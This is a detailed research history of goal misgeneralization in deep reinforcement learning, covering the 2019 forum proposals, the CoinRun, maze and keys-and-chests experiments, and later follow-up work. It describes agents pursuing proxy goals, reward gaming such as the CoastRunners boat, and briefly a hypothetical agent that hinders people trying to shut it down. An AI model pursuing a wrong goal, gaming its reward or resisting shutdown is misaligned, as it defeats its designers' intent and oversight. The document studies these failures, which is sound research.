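# Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning: The AI Safety Camp Project Behind Goal Misgeneralization

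## From a forum idea to a camp project, 2019 to early 2021

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. A small group of researchers met through AI Safety Camp, a program that brings newcomers together online to try a research project, and in 2021 they set out to demonstrate this failure in simple video games. They called it an objective robustness failure, and the name "goal misgeneralization" came later from parallel work at DeepMind. A handful of people had already worked out the idea in 2019 and 2020, in posts and comments on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and two of them had described experiments that would demonstrate it.

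### What a reward does and does not settle

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives a number called the reward as it goes. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network, often over millions of steps, so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The 2021 team used a common design in which one network has two outputs, the actor and the critic. The actor chooses the action, while the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current state. The training algorithm uses that estimate to work out whether an action went better or worse than expected. Because the critic doesn't choose actions, the actor can take actions that the critic rates as poor, as jbkjr and Langosco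 (2021) point out in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*.

All of this happens in a particular range of situations, the training distribution. When the situations later change systematically (a distribution shift), the agent is out of distribution. The reward no longer shapes its behavior, which now depends on what the network learned in training.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of the trouble this can cause. An agent learns to solve mazes in which every door happens to be red. Its reward, R, is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Another reward, R′, is 1 for reaching anything red and 0 otherwise. R and R′ produce the same numbers throughout training, and the learning algorithm works only from those numbers, so it would produce exactly the same network whichever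 reward the programmer had written. If the agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to the door, or it may go just as reliably to the red objects. It may also fail to get anywhere. Even though the programmer wrote the right reward, the agent's behavior in the new maze depends on the inductive bias of the network and training method, which is their built-in tendency to learn some features more easily than others.

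This differs from reward misspecification, where the reward itself is wrong. The standard example of misspecification comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. According to the copy of the post in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and had put the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in circles and collect points without ever finishing the race. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this kind of behavior as meeting the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Broadview Press' *Case Study*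 (2025) still sets the boat example as an exercise for students.

The two failures differ in how much reward the agent gets. The boat does very well on the reward that OpenAI gave it, while the maze agent that heads for red objects does badly on its reward because it is pursuing a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) concede in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the distinction can blur. If the programmer had carelessly written the reward as "reach something red", the agent would have behaved the same way in both mazes, but the fault would have been in the reward.

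### Two axes of robustness

Engineers usually treat robustness as one quantity: how much reward does the system lose when it leaves the training distribution? Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed two. The note, posted in August 2019, grew out of the work on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, of which Vladimir Mikulik was a co-author, and it borrows that paper's central concept. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that itself runs a search, for instance over possible plans, for whatever scores well on an objective of its own. In a new situation such a network can simply break. Or it can go on competently achieving its own objective, which turns out not to be the one used in training. Either way the reward is low. Mikulik's two axes, "capabilities" and "alignment", pull these cases apart. Applied to the maze with the blue door, they give four combinations:

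| | Still aims at the door | Aims at red objects |
|---|---|---|
| **Navigation skills carry over** | Reaches the blue door: the intended result | Reaches red objects reliably: goal misgeneralization |
| **Navigation skills break down** | Gets lost on the way to the door | Gets lost on the way to a red object |

On the single scale, more robustness is always better, but here it depends on the column. Suppose an engineer improves the navigation of an agent in the bottom right cell without changing its objective. The agent moves up the column and now gets what it is after, though its reward does not improve. In a setting more consequential than a maze, that could do real damage. Mikulik gives the example of an agent whose skills extend to situations where people try to shut it down, and which might then hinder them. Mikulik suggests that, for some systems, people might prefer total confusion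 in new situations to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

Mikulik admitted that the old scale had one clear advantage, since anyone can measure it. Nobody had an obvious way to measure the two new axes. A commenter, William_S, suggested applying inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward from observed behavior, to what the agent does out of distribution, then training a fresh agent on the inferred reward and counting the training steps it needs to match the original. More steps would mean a more capable original. The scheme depends on the inference in its first step, which another exchange under *2-D Robustness* challenged.

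The discussion began with a request for an example of a capability failure that was not also an objective failure. Someone suggested an image classifier fooled by a doctored picture of a panda, but the questioner asked why that was not also an objective failure, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately. A better example came from robotics. Robots that search for actions that score well on a hand-written reward often do poorly in new settings because the search is too hard. The commenter who raised this cited a paper they had worked on, *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (Jain, Chan and colleagues, 2021), about robot planners that look only a limited time ahead.

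But the same commenter objected that if you observe a poor planner and explain its behavior by assuming it plans perfectly, you will infer a different reward from the one the designer put in. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They showed that no one can split a policy uniquely into a planning method and a reward, even with a preference for simple explanations. For example, an agent that maximizes R behaves exactly like an agent that minimizes −R, so its behavior alone cannot tell you whether it is pursuing R well or pursuing −R as badly as possible. The questioner asked why, if this is so, two axes are better than one.

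The commenter replied that the theorem was correct but did not matter much in practice. The split is impossible without additional assumptions, but people often have additional information. They can usually tell an incompetent colleague from one who is working toward something else, and with an AI system they can experiment, for example by training it a little further and seeing whether the failure goes away. The commenter also thought the split was worth making because capability failures should fade as systems grow larger, while alignment failures should get worse.

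That last part was a forecast. The rest seems right to me as a defense of the distinction in simple cases. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that watching an agent in more environments does not remove the ambiguity, so anyone who says that an agent "wants" the red object is assuming that it is reasonably good at getting what it wants.

### Two experiments on paper

Meanwhile, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) listed an experiment called "objective unidentifiability". It would train an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then test the agent where those objectives lead to different behavior to see which one it follows. On September 23, 2019, Hubinger expanded this into a fuller proposal based on a maze.

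The agent would train to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow marked the end. The test would use a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. An agent that had learned to navigate only small mazes would get stuck. One that had learned the intended task would go to the end, and one that had learned to find green arrows would navigate the larger maze well but stop at the arrow. One reader was unsure, on seeing the larger maze, which of the two the agent was supposed to reach. The agent's training would not distinguish them either, because the arrow always marked the end.

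Hubinger saw a risk of proving something trivial, because if an experimenter builds two rewards to be identical in training, nobody should be surprised when the agent picks the wrong one. The proposal therefore called for an environment natural enough to show that the problem does not depend on such a setup, yet simple enough that the experimenter could guess the likely proxies in advance. A proxy is a feature or goal that correlates with the reward in training but may not correlate with it elsewhere. Hubinger expected agents to favor proxies that are simple to specify and easy to pursue. He also thought the network would need to be able to learn an internal search, because otherwise it would have no objective that could fail to carry over.

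Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, had drafted a similar proposal and disagreed on that last point. He replied that an agent could learn rules of thumb that look nothing like search and still work well in new places, and that an observer could still describe the agent as having a goal. But he doubted that existing networks would learn general skills from simple environments, and wanted something closer to Minecraft.

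Three days after Hubinger's post, Matthew Barnett proposed a smaller experiment. An agent moves around a maze-like grid containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches, each key can open only one chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. In training, chests are plentiful and keys scarce, so an agent that simply gathers keys will run into enough chests along the way. In the test, keys are plentiful and chests scarce, so an agent that had learned to value keys would go on collecting them long after it had more than it could use. Barnett compared this to the human appetite for calories, which helped our ancestors when food was scarce but now often harms us.

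To strengthen the evidence, Barnett suggested using a much larger test maze, to show that the agent was still competent, and comparing the agent with two hand-coded ones, one optimal at collecting keys and the other at opening chests. One commenter said that an agent that sees the whole grid might learn to go to the nearest key and then the nearest chest, which works whether keys or chests are more common. The failure might therefore appear only if the agent could see just the squares around it. Another commenter warned that hoarding keys would not by itself prove that the agent was a mesa-optimizer.

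### Failure without an inner search

That warning mattered because people were using "inner alignment" in two senses. *Risks from Learned Optimization* used it to mean a match between a mesa-optimizer's objective and the training objective, while Hubinger's maze proposal had used it for any case where capabilities carry over and the objective does not. Hubinger separated the two meanings in November 2020.

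His definitions start from the behavioral objective, which is the goal an agent appears to pursue, or more formally the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behavior. An agent is capability robust if it performs well on its behavioral objective even out of distribution. It is objective robust if pursuing that objective perfectly would lead to nothing bad by the standard of the training objective. Inner alignment is the same condition applied to a mesa-optimizer's internal objective, so only mesa-optimizers can be inner-aligned. An inner-aligned mesa-optimizer is also objective robust, because its behavior follows from the objective it searches with. But an agent can be objective robust without being inner-aligned, since it may not run any search.

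Objective robustness can also fail without a mesa-optimizer. Suppose a lunar lander trains with a landing pad that is always red, and learns a few rules for firing its thrusters based on where the red ground is. It makes no plans and may represent no goal. If the pad were gray and next to a red patch, the lander could still land neatly on the patch. Its behavioral objective would be wrong even though it has no mesa-optimizer. This made the experiments easier to interpret, because researchers could identify an objective robustness failure by watching a network play, without having to establish whether it was an optimizer. That depends on the network's internal workings, as Hubinger and colleagues had stressed, and can't be determined from behavior alone.

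One critic of the new terms asked what "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning meant, and what counted as performing "well" when no agent can do well under every conceivable change. Another expected both kinds of robustness to improve smoothly with more data and computing power, without a sharp divide between them. These are gaps in a general theory, but they matter less in a game where the experimenter has two candidate targets and only needs to see which one the agent heads for.

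### The fifth AI Safety Camp

The camp's fifth edition ran online for four months in 2021, with six teams. Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau formed the team on objective robustness, with Lauro Langosco as an external collaborator. Koch and Langosco had independently thought of demonstrating the failure, according to the contributions statement in the paper by Langosco and colleagues.

Lee Sharkey was on a different team, with Daniel Braun, Joe Kwon and Max Chiswick, that was trying to interpret the inner workings of reinforcement learning agents. They trained a second network to imitate the game so they could search for sequences of play that strongly activated a chosen neuron in the agent. They tried this on an agent that played CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Sharkey suggested that the objective robustness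 team use Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels that includes CoinRun, and he came up with the CoinRun test.

Procgen was a good choice, and it dealt with worries about the 2019 proposals. Its developers had built it to test whether agents generalize, and its varied levels force an agent to learn skills that work in places it has not seen. Shah had doubted that simple environments would do this. Ordinary CoinRun also puts the coin at the far right of every level, so the proxy was already present in a game that other people had designed for another purpose. The team only had to move the coin for the test and did not have to rig the training, as Hubinger had feared an experimenter might.

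Koch, Langosco, Sharkey and Pfau set up and trained the CoinRun agent. Langosco and Pfau modified the Procgen games, which also let the team build versions of Hubinger's maze and Barnett's keys and chests. Langosco ran the experiments that varied the training levels, and Sharkey, with Langosco's help, devised and ran the comparison of actor and critic. The June 2021 forum post lists Le as one of the five collaborators, but the later paper does not list Le as an author. David Krueger and Laurent Orseau joined after the first version was out.

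Shah and Hubinger, who had argued over the design in 2019, advised the project. Chiswick helped adapt the training code and organized the camp with Remmelt Ellen, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Rebecca Baron and Richard Möhn. Adam Gleave commented on drafts. The camp and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, funded the project. Sharkey also had support from the Long Term Future Fund of the Centre for Effective Altruism and from the German Research Foundation.

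jbkjr and Langosco wrote that many forum readers already took the problem for granted, and that the examples were meant for machine learning researchers who did not. They hoped to do for objective robustness what the CoastRunners boat had done for reward misspecification. In CoinRun, they had an agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level.

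## The 2021 experiments

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco et al., 2021) defines a type of failure that can occur when an agent trains to maximize a reward R and something about its environment then changes. If the agent now earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to pursue some other objective R′, it has undergone an objective robustness failure, and R′ is its behavioral objective. An agent that runs past a coin has therefore failed in this way only if it is still playing well.

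To define an objective, the team used the "intentional stance" of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does, even if the goal isn't represented anywhere inside its network. An agent that acts at random has no behavioral objective, because no goal helps predict its actions. The test also excludes the empty objective of "doing whatever this agent does", which would fit any agent. This definition needs only an observer who makes good predictions, whereas Hubinger's 2020 definition relied on perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which nobody can run. The 2021 definition is looser, and Koch and colleagues wanted a more rigorous one that would let researchers check for specific properties inside a network.

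The researchers thought the failure deserved its own name because of the harm it could do. An incompetent system causes accidents, like a self-driving car that fails to brake, but a system that competently pursues the wrong objective can do arbitrarily badly on the true reward.

### When to expect the failure

Koch and colleagues listed three preconditions. First, the training environment has to be varied enough to teach skills that carry over, or the agent tends to memorize sequences of actions that stop working when anything changes. Second, some proxy has to track the reward at least roughly during training. Third, the proxy has to stop tracking the reward in the new environment.

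The first two conditions hold for almost any realistic task, but even when all three hold, the agent may still learn the true reward. The outcome depends mostly on the inductive bias of the network and training method. Drawing on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the team suggested that an agent is more likely to learn a proxy that is simpler than the reward, or one that gives frequent feedback when the reward itself is rare. A proxy also has an advantage when it is easy to predict and the reward is hard to predict without it. In that case a larger network might do better, because it can model the true reward. The 2021 experiments did not test this last idea, because they did not vary the size of the network.

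The team drew an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection roughly maximizes inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible. They want friendship, food and love, which correlated with fitness in the ancestral environment and were much easier to notice and pursue. Koch and colleagues acknowledged that evolution is very different from the algorithms that train neural networks. The analogy makes it plausible that a hard objective in a complex world comes with many easier proxies, but it can't show how often a network will learn one.

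### CoinRun

All four experiments used modified Procgen games. The team trained its agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. By default, each agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, which took about 30 hours on a single V100 graphics processor. The network received the game as pixels and had no memory, so it chose each action from the current frame alone.

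In CoinRun, the agent trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the far right. For the test, the team put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin. Sometimes it ran into the coin by accident, but often it missed the coin and continued to the end of the level. In training, the agent could do well by moving as far right as possible. Koch and colleagues called this an "action space proxy", meaning a goal that is simple in terms of the agent's own actions.

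The team then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of training levels, and tested them all with the coin placed randomly in every level. They counted objective failures, in which the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level, separately from capability failures, in which it died or got stuck before reaching the coin or the end. Objective failures became rarer as the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin rose. In a comment on the forum post by jbkjr and Langosco, Adam Shimi noted that just 2% cut these failures about threefold.

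Shimi also noticed that capability failures became more common. He guessed that a few randomly placed coins might teach the agent that the task involves more than running right, without giving it enough practice to do the harder task well. If so, some of the drop in objective failures came from agents that no longer reached the end, and the threefold figure overstates how many agents had learned to go for the coin.

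### Inside a CoinRun agent

The forum post also reported on a CoinRun agent's network. In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues had published *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun whose critic seemed to assign value to the coin. jbkjr and Langosco put that agent in their modified levels to see whether it would go for a coin in an unusual place. It ran to the end, as theirs had, so the failure was not specific to the team's training.

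This left open whether the critic still assigned value to the coin while the actor ignored it. The team used Hilton's tools to highlight which parts of the image raised the critic's estimate, and on the modified levels the coin generally no longer did. They also looked for features, patterns of activity inside the network that respond to particular things on the screen. On ordinary levels, one feature clearly seemed to detect coins. On the modified levels, several features responded to scenes containing coins, often together with buzzsaws or colored ground, and the team called this result inconclusive. Following the critic's estimate through a single episode gave a clearer result. The estimate may have reacted a little to the coin, but it rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall. The team concluded that the actor and critic had both come to favor the proxy.

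Hilton replied that the agent was without doubt best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but he was more cautious about the interpretability results. The published agent had trained on the older of two slightly different versions of CoinRun, while the team's test levels came from the Procgen version, so the agent was further from its training conditions than the team had realized. The team had also used the modified levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure their effect on the critic. A coin feature might still have had an effect too weak for the method to select it. Even if the coin did matter less, the network might have been detecting it less strongly, the critic might have been giving the detection less weight, or both, as Hilton suspected. He added that the method illustrates each feature with its most extreme examples, so coins can appear in most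 of the pictures even when the feature depends on them only slightly.

These cautions do not cast doubt on the observed behavior, but they mean that the claim about the critic depends heavily on one episode. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) later studied CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Their investigation suggested that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. This is hard to reconcile with the apparent coin detector in the 2020 agent, although separate training runs can produce different networks. An agent that did not represent the coin would also have little basis for detecting that the coin had moved, and so for asking for help.

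### Cheese in the corner

The first maze experiment adapted Hubinger's 2019 proposal. During training, the agent earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner of the maze. When the team placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and still went to the upper right corner. The team classed this as another action space proxy. Shimi was less sure, since finding a way through a maze to a corner is much more complicated than always moving right.

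*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports more complicated behavior in a related agent, which Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5×5 squares. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that the agent was drawn to cheese that looked close. They concluded that the agent pursued different goals in different circumstances.

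The researchers also found 11 channels that tracked the cheese, out of 128 about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. When the researchers replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with numbers from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels was often enough to send the agent toward the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese steered the agent even better, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

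This is consistent with the 2021 result, because training with 25 possible cheese squares gives an agent a reason to look for cheese, and training with one fixed corner does not. But it shows how crude a single behavioral objective can be. By the team's own test of predictive usefulness, "goes to the corner" would be a poor description of the agent trained with 25 squares.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the corner maze as a simpler grid world and varied how often the cheese was away from the corner during training. With ordinary training, the agent kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% or more of levels. They had expected such a threshold. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels and perfect play scores 1, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01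 on average, so a training process that gets within 0.01 of the best possible score may never correct it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with training based on regret, the gap between what the agent earns on a level and the most it could have earned there. An adversary keeps selecting levels where regret is high. For an agent that ignores cheese, those are levels with the cheese away from the corner, so it sees more of them. They proved that an agent within some margin of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within that margin of the best true reward on any mix of levels it later meets. In the corner maze, every regret-based method they tried succeeded when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. But the proof assumes a perfect adversary, and the real adversaries did worse as these levels became rarer. The method also needs a reward that is correct in the rare levels.

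They cite the published version of the CoinRun experiment as showing that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels prevents the failure, which is a stronger claim than a threefold reduction. Their own 10% threshold suggests that the CoinRun figure can't be assumed to hold in other games.

### Yellow star or red gem

In CoinRun and the corner maze, the agent preferred a position to a visible object. For the second maze, the team removed the positional clue by putting the goal, a yellow gem, in a random place during training. The agent then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner. Koch and colleagues called this "observation ambiguity" because color and shape had both identified the goal in training. The choice is a mistake if the designer wanted the agent to collect gems rather than yellow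 objects.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) studied a version of the maze in which the agent trained on a yellow line and then chose between a yellow gem and a red line. It reported that shrinking the game image to the 64×64 pixels the agent receives made the lines vanish about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. In many of the mazes, then, the agent could not see the red line, which may partly explain its apparent preference for the gem.

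They fixed this by building a smaller maze with clearly visible objects, where a training run took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours. They trained more than 1,000 agents. Of the first 100, which differed only in their random seed (the number that sets the network's starting weights and the training levels), most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem.

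They attribute this to how the network receives color. An image arrives as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. The green grid shows both the green line and the yellow gem, but only the line has the familiar shape. In the red grid, the agent mainly sees the gem. On plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for only 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line, which on black is visible in only one grid, and expected no misgeneralization. When these agents chose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain.

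*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite overall tendency. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, some with one goal and some with two goals in sequence, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than color did. Each agent's preferences were also fairly consistent. Scores given to the objects based on some of an agent's choices correctly predicted which object it would choose more often for about 90% of the remaining pairs. What an agent learned to value in the first stage of training persisted through the second, even when the second goal did not share it.

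They used only one random seed for each training sequence, though the large number of sequences partly makes up for that. Together, the studies make it hard to attribute the 2021 result to a simple preference for color. The agent's choice depends on the objects, how the image encodes them, what the agent learned earlier and, in some cases, chance.

### Keys and chests

The last experiment followed Barnett's proposal, in which only opening a chest earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

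Koch and colleagues classed this as an instrumental goal, since keys matter only for opening chests. They described the behavioral objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Shimi proposed "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" instead. If Shimi was right, the main harm was delay, apart from the episodes when the agent got stuck on its inventory. The team discounted future reward by 0.1% per step in training, so a chest opened 100 steps late would lose only about 10% of its value. This makes the experiment less clear-cut than CoinRun, where the agent often missed the reward altogether.

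In their own version, Abdel Sadek and colleagues again found that ordinary training misgeneralized until roughly 10% of levels had many keys and few chests. One of the more flexible regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training here. It estimated the best possible score on a level from the agent's highest score there so far. Agents rarely scored well by chance when chests were scarce, so the adversary underestimated how badly they were doing. When the researchers supplied the true best score, the same method worked at every nonzero share of these levels they tested.

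### What the agent could have known

During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so nothing showed the CoinRun agent that the coin itself mattered. One could object that going to the end was therefore as reasonable as the behavior its designers intended. Koch and colleagues accepted the premise but replied that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard. Complex environments are likely to contain many features that correlate with reward in training but not later, and the designer may not know which ones they are.

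They compared this with inverse reinforcement learning, where infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behavior, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had pointed out in 2000. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh later separated two reasons for this. Some reward functions differ only in ways that never affect behavior, such as their scale. Others lead to the same behavior in the environments where an observer has watched the agent but to different behavior elsewhere, so watching it in other environments can help to tell them apart. In the 2021 experiments, the agent is in the observer's position, because it has to generalize from a history of rewards that several goals fit equally well. The runs with randomly placed coins apply the corresponding remedy by adding levels where those goals lead to different behavior.

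The reply works for CoinRun and the two mazes, though accepting it means conceding that the agent made no error of inference. Keys and chests is a stronger answer to the objection, because in training the agent was rewarded for every chest it opened and never for picking up a key. It had evidence that the chests mattered and still went after surplus keys. In the later grid-world experiments, agents also kept choosing the corner even when a small share of their training levels showed that this was wrong. Training can therefore leave a wrong goal in place even when there is evidence against it, if that evidence is rare. Koch and colleagues claimed only that such failures exist and that there are good reasons to expect more of them, not that they had proved the failures would occur in systems people care about.

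### Reception

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* appeared as a poster on July 23, 2021, at the *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* workshop at ICML, a major machine learning conference. This put it close to the audience the team had hoped to reach. The conference page for the poster lists only two of the five collaborators, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey.

Rohin Shah, by then at DeepMind, made the work the highlight of an issue of his Alignment Newsletter. He was glad that someone had finally run the experiments, and he singled out CoinRun as an especially clear case of skills carrying over without the objective. Shah had advised the project, so his praise was not independent. In the same issue he summarized a companion post by Koch and Langosco on terminology. He strongly preferred to define the problem by how a system behaves in new situations, without assuming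 that it contains an explicit objective.

In a comment on the forum post, Neel Nanda praised the videos of the agents and suggested cutting them into short clips, since the CoastRunners boat example had spread partly because it was funny and easy to share. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, presented the experiments to a wider audience in a YouTube video titled "We Were Right! Real Inner Misalignment". The title overstated the evidence if inner misalignment is taken in its narrow sense, which applies only to mesa-optimizers, because the team had not shown that any of its agents was one.

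## The ICML 2022 version

A year after the workshop, ICML published a revised version of the paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in its main proceedings. The revision kept the four games, replaced Dennett's intentional stance with a formal definition, added several experiments and renamed the failure "goal misgeneralization".

The list of authors had changed too. David Krueger of the University of Cambridge joined after the first preprint. According to the paper's contributions statement, he proposed the new definition and one of the maze experiments, and had a large part in the writing. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind ran the test of the definition, following a specification by Langosco and Krueger. Orseau joined after ICML's deadline for adding authors, so he is listed as an author in the version on the preprint server arXiv but not in the proceedings, where Langosco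 and colleagues thank him for contributions "worthy of authorship". James Le, from the 2021 team, is on neither list.

### Agents and devices

The new definition turns the 2021 test of predictive usefulness into a comparison between two kinds of prediction. It uses the distinction between agents and devices that Orseau drew in 2018 with Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg. In their sense, an agent acts toward a goal, while a device, such as an automatic door, only maps what it observes to an action.

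Suppose you have recorded a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that a policy went through. List the goals R that the policy might have, and give each a prior probability η(R). For each goal, work out p(τ | R), the probability that a system pursuing R would have produced τ. Then multiply each of these by its prior and add them up:

A(τ) = Σ η(R) · p(τ | R)

Langosco and colleagues call this the agent mixture. The device mixture is the same kind of sum over all the devices d under consideration:

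D(τ) = Σ η(d) · p(τ | d)

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and A(τ) exceeds D(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces there. Bayes' rule then gives each goal R a probability proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R). The most likely goal is the best guess at the behavioral objective.

For a device d, p(τ | d) is the probability that running d produces the trajectory τ. The corresponding probability for an agent depends on an assumption about how well a system pursues its goal. One popular assumption is that a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with the reward R assigns to it. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that this assumption cannot be inferred from behavior alone, so anyone applying the definition has to supply it.

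Orseau tried the definition out on a grid of 20×20 squares. Each candidate goal was a single square, and all goals had the same prior. A system with a goal stepped toward it, except that with probability ε it moved at random, and the calculation averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1. The devices saw only the type of square in front of them (empty, wall, start or goal). Langosco and colleagues give the results as negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a more probable trajectory:

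| Type of trajectory | −log A(τ) | −log D(τ) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In distribution:** shortest path to the usual goal square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| **Goal misgeneralization:** shortest path to the usual square, though the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| **Capability failure:** random steps, unless they cross a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| **Robust:** shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

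For goal misgeneralization, the difference is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9, so the behavior is e^15.9, or about 8 million, times as likely if the policy is an agent. Starting from equal odds on agent and device, you would be almost certain that it is an agent. For the capability failure, the difference is 69 − 72 = −3, which gives odds of e^−3, about 0.05 to 1, and a probability of about 0.05 that the policy is an agent. The printed value of 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of about −2.6, and rounding 72 and 69 to whole numbers can explain the gap. The misgeneralizing and robust policies get the same probability because both are goal-directed and they differ only in reward.

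This is a weak test, because the team generated the trajectories by rule instead of taking them from a trained network. The capability failure, for example, was a 50-step random walk that switched to the path between the usual start and goal if it crossed that path. A method that mistook this for goal-directed behavior would be useless. As the appendix describes them, the in-distribution and misgeneralizing trajectories follow the same shortest paths to the same square, and only the intended goal differs. Yet their agent figures are 5.7 and 14.1. Langosco and colleagues do not explain this difference, though it does not change the conclusion.

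The team did not compute the mixtures for any of its trained agents. CoinRun would have offered both kinds of failure, since Langosco and colleagues' conference slides illustrate a capability failure there by changing the contrast of the agent's input image. But the result could depend heavily on which devices are allowed. "Press right, and jump if something is in the way" is a rule that maps observations to actions. If the list of devices included such a rule with a high enough prior, the CoinRun agent might count as a device, and its failure would not be goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They add that the division into agents and devices does not naturally fit multi-agent systems.

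The definition also doesn't specify how little reward counts as low. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue more generally in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that comparing an agent with the best possible performance cannot distinguish a suboptimal outcome from a catastrophic one. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what people would get from a very simple course of events unrelated to their preferences, which is typically far worse. Performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline value toward the orthogonal value. By this standard the CoinRun agent does no harm, since a level with no player also earns nothing. Its reward is low only compared with what it could have earned. Keys and chests is harder to classify, because the main harm there may be only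 delay.

### The coin and the wall

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the team worked out how often such an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed visible coins less often than this baseline. Seeing the coin therefore seems to have a small effect on where the agent goes, and Langosco and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that it "generally ignores the coin completely".

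They also explain that they counted deaths and stuck agents on each agent's own training levels, but counted missed coins on levels with randomly placed coins. Because the two failure rates come from different levels, it is harder to tell how much of the improvement from random coins came from agents no longer reaching the end, a possibility Shimi raised in a comment on the 2021 results.

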